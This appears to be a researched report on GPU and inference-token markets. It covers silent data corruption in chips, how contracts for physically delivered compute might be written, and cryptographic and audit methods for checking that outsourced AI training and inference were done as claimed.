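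Ordinary cloud contracts leave much of the measuring to the seller or the customer. DigitalOcean calculates all downtime itself and compensates customers with credits that expire after 90 days. In Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements*, downtime starts only when the customer reports a failure, so an unnoticed fault at midnight costs the provider nothing until morning. Nvidia's agreement for its DGX Cloud service comes closer to metering a quantity:

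capacity availability = delivered system hours ÷ committed system hours.

If one of 125 servers is missing for a whole month, availability is 99.2%. This measure counts a slow server the same as a fast one. Nvidia pays in credit towards a future order, which is worth little to a buyer who reached the provider through an exchange and may never deal with it again.

### Chips that give wrong answers

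A chip can pass every speed test and still calculate incorrectly. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the chip reports no error. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta encountered this problem when it added AMD's MI350X chips to its fleet. Meta cut the rate of training failures to less than half its peak by fixing this and two kinds of memory fault.

Wrong results are rarely obvious. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in a data-centre GPU using 63 small test programs. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinities or invalid numbers, which software can easily catch. The rest produced ordinary-looking but wrong numbers.

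*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, and the paper treats these counts as a lower bound. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a cluster of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one defective GPU, compared with less than 1% for a server of eight. The Google and Meta figures cover several kinds of chip, so the rate for a particular GPU model could be quite different.

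An acceptance test is unlikely to find such a chip. On one Google server platform, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective. Mitra and colleagues measured how often AI chips with known defects produced wrong outputs during training. The median rate was about one wrong output every 1,090 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). If errors came at a steady rate, a 72-hour test of a typical defective chip would have about a 6% chance of encountering an error.

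In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues examined 15 servers that a cloud provider had already rejected for silent errors. They trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy server, then compared the intermediate results. Three of the 15 produced no errors in that experiment. Some of the 15 had initially passed the provider's tests and started failing only after customers used them for training. The provider can run its full tests only between customers, so it cannot repeat them during a reservation of several months.

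Meta takes 45 to 60 days to test its whole fleet during maintenance, which is longer than a one-month delivery. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work. In Meta (2022), the short tests found 70% of the corruption in the fleet within 15 days, but only the maintenance tests could find the rest.

The damage from silent corruption varies widely. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on most faulty servers performed about as well as those trained on healthy ones, although their parameters drifted apart. On a few servers, errors ruined the model during fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower task. They also cite Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted Llama 3's training six times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Few hours may therefore be lost, but a customer who discovers the problem late could lose weeks of work on the whole cluster.

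Assigning blame is difficult because the seller may not know about the defect either. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their manufacturers for analysis, choosing cases worth studying. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those chips. A delivery contract that let buyers reject any chip suspected of silent errors would invite disputes that nobody could settle quickly. A more practical contract would require regular tests and the replacement of suspect machines, without deciding who was at fault.

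### What physical delivery would require

A futures contract with physical delivery would have to turn these checks into rules that the buyer and seller accept before they know each other's identity. Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* already describe a marketplace where customers see a cluster's specifications, region and available capacity but learn the provider's name only after the provider accepts the reservation.

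The contract must state when access begins, how late it may begin, and what the buyer receives for a delay. It must also specify the number of hours to be delivered. CME's 730 hours are an average month, which works for cash settlement, but June has 720 hours and July has 744. Finally, the contract must define what event counts as delivery. Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), a purchase counts as an accepted contract once the customer has paid and received access and the server is operational and usable.

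The exchange could run a full burn-in on each supplier's clusters before the delivery month, a short check at handover, and surprise checks afterwards. Freezing each version of the requirements, as SF Compute does, would help because buyer and seller may trade years before delivery, and neither should be able to change the grade after the trade.

A refund in proportion to the missing hours is fair when every server works independently, but in a large training job, one missing server can stop all the others. Spheron, a cloud vendor quoting SemiAnalysis, describes providers of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks that promise 99% uptime for each server but 95% for the rack, and count the rack as available when 16 of its 18 servers work. A delivery contract could likewise set a minimum number of working GPUs, with proportional refunds above it and a full refund for any hour below it.

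SF Compute refunds customers when a server fails and can move them to a healthy one. Any healthy server of the same grade can replace one that works alone, but a server in a training cluster needs a replacement on the same network, so the seller has to keep spares there.

A clearing house would need an arbiter who has access to the machines' records and must rule within days. Disputes can take much longer under SF Compute's current terms. Customers must claim for June's downtime by 7 July, and the company has until 29 August to decide. A customer who waits for that decision and then disputes it must give the company another 120 days before starting arbitration, which would be late December. The terms also exclude compensation for lost business or data. A clearing house could not hold both sides' deposits for six months over a one-month contract.

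*Commodification of Compute* (Kristensen, Wender and Anthony, 2024) was an early attempt to combine all of these functions. It proposed a Global Compute Exchange where futures would end in delivery. Firms called guarantors would vouch for traders and could close out sellers who could not show, as expiry approached, that they had the capacity. A seller who failed to deliver would lose a deposit of digital tokens, and the buyer would receive compensation. The plan has the right parts, but its sample performance grades use phrases such as "moderately above the reference configuration", which an arbiter could not apply without numbers.

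| | SF Compute | Compute Exchange | Global Compute Exchange (2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality standard | Hardware list and burn-in thresholds | SiliconMark baseline | Grades for performance, uptime and energy efficiency |
| Check on the supplier | Tests before delivery, then control of the servers | Benchmarks | Regular capacity audits and performance checks |
| Remedy for failure | Refund for unexcused downtime, on a timely claim | Cash for breach of the service agreement | Compensation for the buyer; seller loses its deposit |
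| First decision in a dispute | SF Compute | Compute Exchange | Arbitration, details left open |

SF Compute has the most precise standard, but it decides claims about a service it sells and operates. Compute Exchange presents itself as a neutral arbiter, but it charges providers a commission and buyers nothing, so it has some reason to keep providers happy. A futures exchange would do better to let someone whose income doesn't depend on either side decide claims.

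Single eight-GPU servers would be the easiest product to start with. A tester can check one without reserving a whole cluster, a substitute can come from another supplier, and a proportional refund covers most of the harm. Single servers would be of little use for a large training run, though.

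## How can anyone check a computation without repeating all of it?

A company that rents GPUs and runs its own code on them mostly needs hardware checks, such as burn-ins and surprise benchmarks, because it chose the program and can see its progress and results. A company that hands over a whole job needs evidence about the computation itself. It might send a provider a model, a dataset and training settings, and receive a trained model two weeks later. The provider could have skipped a third of the data or used less precise arithmetic to finish sooner, and the model might still do well on ordinary tests.

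### Running the job twice

The obvious check is to run the whole job again somewhere else and compare the results. This doubles the cost, so a $665,000 training run would cost $1.33 million. The buyer could avoid paying for a second rental by using its own machines, but a buyer with that much spare capacity would have had little need for the provider.

Repeating a job takes less time when the job is generating text. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all its tokens together. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at three to five times.

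Comparing the results is harder than it sounds, because two honest runs often disagree. Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. With only three significant digits, the order of an addition changes its result:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is so small that rounding removes it. GPUs keep more digits than this, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on how the software divides the work, so the sums differ slightly. Occasionally the difference changes which word a language model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can change.

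In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model set to always select the most likely next token. In theory, all the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

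Thinking Machines Lab traced the differing answers to the way servers batch requests. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software divides its additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach.

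A checker can also reproduce a run without slowing the provider down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from unmodified software by matching the chip model, the software versions, the way GPUs shared the work, and the batch size. This failed only for a few routines for compressed models, which add numbers in a random order. The only extra information the provider has to record is the batch size each time it runs the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the exact output of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the checker doesn't need to own the same chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) likewise tries to reproduce a GPU's rounding for auditors.

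Rounding errors can provide evidence of which chip was used, since results from an A100 and an H100 differ in their last digits. But A100s in the PCIe and SXM formats gave identical results, so this test may miss a swap to a slower format of the same chip.

Large training runs are harder to reproduce because the GPUs also add up one another's results over the network. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making a 7-billion-parameter training job reproducible on eight H100s slowed it by 1.6–8.2%. But when GPUs split individual layers of a model between them, the reproducible settings cut communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

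A checker can instead accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines how the software picks among likely tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match even when the two use different setups, and the checker can look for providers whose mismatches are too many or too large. The checker must set a tolerance that passes honest providers but still catches dishonest ones.

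### Random audits

A buyer with many tasks can re-run a random sample of them. If a share *b* of the tasks are bad and the buyer checks *n*, then

chance of finding at least one bad task = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

If 5% of tasks are bad, 60 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on whether the provider did 10,000 tasks or a million, so the buyer can check a smaller share of the tasks as volume grows. Audits work badly against rare faults. If one task in 1,000 is bad, the buyer needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding one, and a single sabotaged step in a long training run will probably go undetected.

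A deposit lets the buyer audit less often. The rule for surprise hardware checks also gives the size of the deposit here. If cheating on a task saves the provider *s* and the buyer audits each task with probability *p*, the deposit must exceed

*s*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

With a saving of $1,000 and a 2% chance of an audit, that comes to $49,000. With a 10% chance it is only $9,000.

One deposit can back many tasks, because a provider that cheats more often is more likely to have a cheated task audited. This works only if the provider must also repay what it saved on the tasks that nobody audited. Otherwise, cheating on 100 tasks would save it $100,000, with an 87% chance of losing $49,000.

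Penalizing honest providers by mistake raises the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the model in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), the penalty must exceed *s* ÷ (*d* − *e*), where *s* is what a provider gains by cheating, *d* is the chance that a cheating provider is penalized and *e* is the chance that an honest one is. If *s* is $1,000, *d* is 2% and *e* is 0.5%, the penalty must exceed about $66,700. If *e* were as high as *d*, no penalty would deter cheating. An auditor who sets the tolerance for rounding too tightly therefore punishes honest providers and weakens the deterrent.

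For training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine audits, deposits and a tolerance:

1. The buyer publishes the starting model, the data and the training settings.
2. The provider trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It then publishes a hash of its records, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters them.
3. Only now does a random draw select the intervals to audit. A provider that knew them in advance could do just those intervals honestly.
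4. A committee re-runs the selected intervals from the saved checkpoints. It compares its gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model, with the provider's. A difference above a limit measured beforehand on honest runs counts as cheating.

The audits added 14.3% to the computation. The system caught every attack in the tests, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic, and with fixed settings it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of about 2,000.

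The buyer still has to trust that most of the committee is honest and that somebody measured the limit properly. The committee also needs access to the training data. Cheating that changes the gradients by less than the limit will pass, although the attacks Su and colleagues designed to exploit this did not achieve their aims.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed checking a training run by replaying parts of it, a method they called proof-of-learning. Later papers found that a provider could forge the proof.

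### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An auditor needs enough hardware to re-run a stretch of training, but in a dispute game, a far weaker computer can determine which of two providers is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes one such game from Gensyn, which builds a network for outsourced machine learning.

The buyer gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the buyer, looks for the first point at which their computations parted. In a run of 8,000 steps, this could go as follows:

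1. Each provider sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 400 steps. The hashes match up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.
2. Both providers re-run those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20 steps. The referee again picks the first interval that ends in different hashes.
3. Both re-run that interval of 20 steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the step where they diverged.
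4. For that step, each provider sends hashes of what went into and came out of every operator, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operator at which the two lists differ.
5. If the providers started from the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee computes that one operator and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

Each provider repeats only 420 steps, or about 5% of the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

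The method fails if honest providers get different hashes because of rounding. Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that always add in the same order, even on different GPUs. On an A100, RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one 126% longer. With two providers, the training job uses about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, and the fine-tuning job about 4.5 times. The published version works only on single GPUs and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many GPUs and mostly 16-bit or smaller numbers.

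*Verde* guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If both providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle, and this can happen even if they don't conspire. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the example of a job that looks for objects in images. Two lazy providers could always agree by answering "no object" every time, which takes no work and is often correct. Fines for cheating and bounties for exposing it can make honesty the better choice. Two providers that rent from the same data centre might also return the same wrong answer because of a shared fault.

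The *TAO* system of Yao and colleagues avoids running every job twice. A provider posts a result and a deposit, and the result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. A challenger re-runs the job, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to one operator. *TAO* accepts differences within a set tolerance for each operator, so providers can use ordinary software. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system added 0.3% to the response time. In a dispute over one of the four test models, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as the original run.

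Either of two tests can check the last operator. The first compares the operator's error with the largest error that rounding could cause in theory, and needs no trusted judge. But this theoretical limit is loose, and attackers who stayed within it changed the Qwen model's output in up to 2.4% of attempts. The second test uses limits measured on real GPUs. These limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. No attack succeeded against them, but a committee has to apply them, and most of its members must be honest. Challengers also need the model itself, so *TAO* suits open models better than secret ones.

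### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Some computations are much easier to check than to perform. One is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a product without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose a provider claims that the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. The buyer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and compares them. If *C* is correct, they are always equal. Take this example, in which the last entry of *C* should be 50:

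*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 51].

With *r* = (1, 1), the buyer gets *Br* = (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93), but *Cr* = (41, 94), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* both equal (19, 43), so the buyer misses the error.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes a short proof that a wrong product passes one round of the test at most half the time. The chance that it passes 20 rounds, each with a fresh random column, is below one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations, and each round of the test takes about 6*n*². If *n* is 12,000, 20 rounds take about a two-hundredth as many operations as the multiplication.

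The buyer doesn't have to trust anyone, but must keep *r* secret until the provider has committed to *C*. The test requires exact arithmetic, so the job has to use whole numbers or the buyer has to allow for rounding. It checks only the multiplications. The buyer also needs all three matrices, which can mean moving a huge amount of data.

Another limit, noted in *Maverick* (2026), is that the test saves almost nothing when a matrix multiplies a single column, because checking the result takes about as much work as computing it. A GPU that generates text for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication. The test saves much more work in training and with large batches.

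### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that it carried out a specified computation without revealing the model or other private data. The buyer relies on cryptography instead of a second provider, a committee or a chip maker. In outline, the provider

1. converts the model from floating-point numbers to an exact arithmetic on whole numbers;
2. publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later;
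3. runs the model and keeps the intermediate results;
4. produces a proof that all these results are consistent with one another and with the commitment.

The fourth step relies heavily on a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of random questions. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Tables of permitted inputs and outputs handle functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications.

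The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof. In November 2026, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, published measurements of several systems on Nvidia A100s. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Computation | Time to produce the proof | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, one layer, 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341 times |
| Inference, one layer, 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249 times |
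| One fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

The slowdowns for inference understate how long a complete proof would take. The model has 32 layers, so proving all of them would take about 25 minutes. An A100 running at its rated speed needs at least 0.09 seconds to process 2,048 tokens with such a model. Even if the chip takes three times that long in practice, the proof would take more than 5,000 times as long as the inference.

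The fine-tuning figures seem too high. A slowdown of 11,100 times implies that the ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds, but an A100 running at its rated speed would need longer than that for a full step of this size. The developers of the fine-tuning system report a slowdown of about 1,000 times, which is more consistent with the chip's speed. At that rate, a step that costs one cent to run would cost about $10 to prove.

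Checking a proof is usually quick, but it can take longer than repeating the work. Checking the proof for the longer fine-tuning step took 40 seconds, while the step itself takes well under a second on the same GPU. A buyer who has a GPU and is allowed to see the data would do better to re-run the step.

Some newer systems are much faster. The startup Attestable proves 53 tokens a second from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on one H100. At $3.00 per GPU-hour, this costs about $16 per million tokens, which could be acceptable for valuable or sensitive work. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system by 12 August 2026, so outsiders could not judge whether a false proof could pass.

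Other researchers save time by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along a path through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. The buyer gets a weaker guarantee, because an error outside that path can go undetected.

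*zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves how well the finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. The proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. It would suit a buyer who cares only about the model's quality, but it doesn't show how much computing the training took.

Even a complete proof covers only the computation the buyer specified. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses parameters that reduce it to a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, although the provider did little of the work. The buyer can prevent this by fixing the exact parameters in advance, which is easy with a public model but difficult when the provider keeps its model secret.

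### Who pays for the checking?

Audits and challenges deter cheating only if somebody carries them out. If every provider is honest, a checker who earns money only by exposing cheats spends money on checks and earns nothing. The checker stops, and providers can again cheat without being caught. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) states that if nobody would cheat and checking costs anything, the checker's best strategy is to report success without checking.

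*opML* (2024) models the result as a game in which the provider sometimes cheats and the checker sometimes checks. Let *C* be the cost of a check, *R* the reward for catching a cheat, and *L* the checker's own loss if a bad result gets through. The provider then cheats in a share of cases equal to

*C* ÷ (*R* + *L*).

If a check costs $10, the reward is $400 and the loss is $100, the provider cheats 2% of the time. Raising the reward to $1,900 would lower this to 0.5%, but no finite reward brings it to zero.

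One response is to pay checkers whether or not they find an error. An early proposal, *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016), would have changed the rules of the Ethereum blockchain to reward checking. *TAO* supplements volunteer checks with random audits, which it funds by charging users a fee.

Steady pay gives checkers a new incentive to approve everything without checking. An exchange could plant some wrong results and dismiss checkers that miss them. *It Takes Two* (2024) suggests making each checker's pay depend on the other checkers' reports as well as its own.

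The dilemma is milder for a buyer who checks its own job, because the buyer bears the loss from a bad result. It is worst in an anonymous market where everyone assumes that someone else is checking. A futures exchange could avoid much of the problem by using its trading fees to pay auditors. Fully re-running 2% of the work would cost about 2% of the rent, or 6 cents on a $3.00 GPU-hour.

### Which method suits which job?

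| Method | Extra cost | Whom or what the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full second run | About 100%, less for generated text | Whoever does the second run |
| Random audits | 14.3% in *OVIG*'s tests | The auditors, and a deposit large enough to deter cheating |
| Dispute game with two providers | About 230% for *Verde* with a 1-billion-parameter model | At least one of the two providers |
| Freivalds' test | Under 1% of a large matrix multiplication, plus data transfer | Its own random numbers |
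| Zero-knowledge proof | Often 1,000 times the original cost or more | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

For a small job, a second run is usually the best choice. An hour on eight GPUs costs $24 at $3.00 per GPU-hour, which is too little to justify setting up an elaborate protocol. A buyer with thousands of small jobs can re-run a random sample of 60, preferably with a different provider.

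A frontier training run, one that produces a developer's most capable model, is too expensive to repeat or to prove in full. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that a full proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. They propose checking samples instead. The developer would make its training reproducible, publish hashes of intermediate results during the run, and prove only the steps that an auditor selects. A device on the network would record the traffic between servers so that the developer couldn't fabricate a run.

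They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the cost of the proofs. In June 2026 they expected a working prototype to take about three years. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

This design is more useful to governments that want to verify a developer's claims than to the developer itself. A developer that runs its own code on a rented cluster already knows what program it started. It can occasionally repeat a training step on different GPUs and compare the results, which may also expose a chip that silently miscalculates.

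If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, the best way to check the work depends on whether the buyer can punish cheating. If an exchange holds a deposit and can appoint an auditor, random audits are much cheaper than the alternatives. If the seller can disappear without losing anything, the buyer needs evidence before it pays. It can have a second provider run the same job, demand a proof if the job is small and valuable enough, or rely on the chip's attestation if it trusts the manufacturer. Proofs and attestation are better suited to confidential data, because auditors and second providers normally have to see the inputs.

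None of these methods measures GPU-hours. A seller who owes 1,000 H100-hours could finish the buyer's job correctly on fewer or cheaper chips and pass every check of the result, but the buyer would not receive all the hours it paid for. These checks therefore suit contracts for finished work, where the buyer wants only the result, while contracts for GPU-hours still depend on testing the hardware.

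## Is a token from one provider the same as a token from another?

AI companies most often sell finished work as text, which they bill by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model buys tokens and doesn't care whether an H100 or a TPU produced them, so a futures contract on tokens would hide the differences between chips. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to cover rented hardware, but its request for comment mentions "access to a stated volume of LLM inference tokens" as a possible alternative.

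### A design for token futures

*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) sets out a full contract. Its unit, the Standard Inference Token, is one token produced by a model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 67% on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics). Xing took these thresholds from the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. A token from any model that meets all three would count, much as an oil contract accepts crude from any well if the crude meets the contract's sulphur limit.

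Each contract covers a million tokens, with six monthly and four quarterly expiries. It settles in cash against an average of providers' prices, weighted by volume, in which no provider can count for more than 30%. The index first adjusts each price for the model's capability:

adjusted price = listed price × (score of the standard ÷ score of the provider's model).

Xing doesn't define the score. If it is the plain average of the three benchmarks, the standard scores 81.7 and a perfect model would score 100, so the adjustment can lower a price by at most 18%. A model that costs ten times as much as the standard would enter the index at more than eight times the standard's price. If customers switched to that model, the index would therefore rise, just as a changing mix of rentals can distort a GPU index.

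Xing rules out physical delivery because nobody can store tokens. But a seller could deliver an account with credit for a million tokens, to be used within the month.

To estimate how well the contract would protect a buyer, Xing simulated 10,000 price paths over three years. The simulated price falls by about 30% a year, returns quickly to this trend after a disturbance, and jumps about three times a year, usually upwards. In the baseline scenario, hedging cut the standard deviation of a company's costs over 12 months from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens, a 64% reduction. Xing reports reductions of 62–78% across all scenarios.

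These results are weak evidence. Xing calls the settings calibrated but gives no data to support them. With these settings, a token price near $2 would have a standard deviation of only about 60 cents, far below $1.80. The range also conflicts with the 78–91% reductions in variance that Xing reports for the three scenarios, which correspond to cuts in standard deviation of 53–70%. Most importantly, the simulation has a single token price, but a real company pays its own provider's price. Xing notes that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold between providers, so the basis could be large.

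Xing also argues against futures on GPUs themselves, because new chips arrive every 18–24 months, performance has too many dimensions to standardise, and Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for high-end AI chips. Xing considers futures on GPU time, the kind CME plans, more feasible. The first two objections also apply to tokens, because models become outdated and differ in many ways.

Token futures and GPU futures would suit different companies. Better software can make tokens cheaper while GPU rents rise, so token futures could fail to protect a cloud company that sells them, and GPU futures could fail to protect a company that buys tokens.

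### What a token count leaves out

Tokens are less uniform than kilowatt-hours, to which Xing compares them. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever generates it, but the amount of text in a token depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model's tokeniser cuts a report into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 1,250, the report costs 25% more to process with the second model at the same price per token. Models also differ in how much they write. At the same price per token, a model that reasons for 8,000 tokens before it answers costs four times as much as one that needs 2,000, even if both answers are right.

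The tokens a model reads usually cost less than the tokens it writes, because a GPU reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. Xing's unit covers only the tokens a model writes. Suppose a law firm has a model summarise a 100,000-token contract in 500 tokens, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading costs 10 cents and writing costs a quarter of a cent, so a future on written tokens would cover about 2% of the firm's bill.

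Tokens from different providers also arrive at different speeds. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared 13 providers of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in its Korean-language report *Kimi K2.6 API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*. Nebius was the fastest at 226 tokens a second, and Parasail came fifth at 167. A 10,000-token answer would take 44 seconds from Nebius and 60 from Parasail, a difference that a programmer waiting for it would notice.

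### One model, many providers

An exchange could avoid some of these differences by naming a single model, such as Kimi K2.6. Its weights are open, so anyone can download them and offer the model as a service. However, providers that start from the same weights can still deliver different products.

A provider can quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but may give worse answers. Providers can also change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction, to every request without telling the customer.

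Faulty software can do more damage than either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of an earlier Kimi model on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Many of the roughly 4,000 test requests should have led to a tool call, in which the model asks another program to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM, running the published parameters, produced 218.

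The main fault was that vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's answer should begin, so the model often continued with plain text instead of answering. After Moonshot and the engineer fixed this and a second formatting error, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with extra software that vLLM lacked, so a provider that downloads the model doesn't get all the software that the official service relies on.

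In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot wrote that its model's performance was inconsistent across providers and that customers had no easy way to check. Moonshot published a test for providers that year. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a provider the prompts Moonshot used and compares the provider's tool calls with those of the official service. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some providers were only 61–72% similar to the reference.

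A broader version came out with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, this version first checks that the vendor enforces the right settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the earlier complaints. It then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers, which can expose quantization and memory faults that short answers miss. Moonshot's full trial took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20s each, or about 240 GPU-hours.

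The verifier is useful to a customer choosing a vendor, but Moonshot competes with the companies it tests and treats its own service as correct. In the announcement, Moonshot gives scores only for that service and promises a public ranking of vendors. An exchange would want someone else to run the test. It also couldn't assume that a developer's own service always works correctly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

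### Testing the text that comes back

A buyer can check a provider without its help by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 20–25 prompts from both. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the characters match, and then calculated

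distance = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If both groups of outputs come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. In simulations that compared tokens, the test detected quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text at a median rate of 77%. When it compared characters instead, it detected every swap between models except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

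Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each being one company's service for one model. They covered nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all of theirs. On one task, Perplexity's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

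A failed test shows that the answers differ, not that the provider cheated. Gao and colleagues accepted only 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the model as honest, so a provider that added a system prompt could fail too. A later test tries to allow for such choices. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also consider a provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper model, which is harder to detect than a complete swap. Their test works as follows:

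1. The checker runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how unlikely the model finds the text. The score is *z* = (measured surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability.
2. The checker finds the one temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to about zero. This absorbs most settings that shift every answer together.
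3. It counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if there are more of them than honest variations of the model would normally produce, which in these tests meant more than 5 to 8 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from cheaper models. When these made up 10% of 200 answers, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

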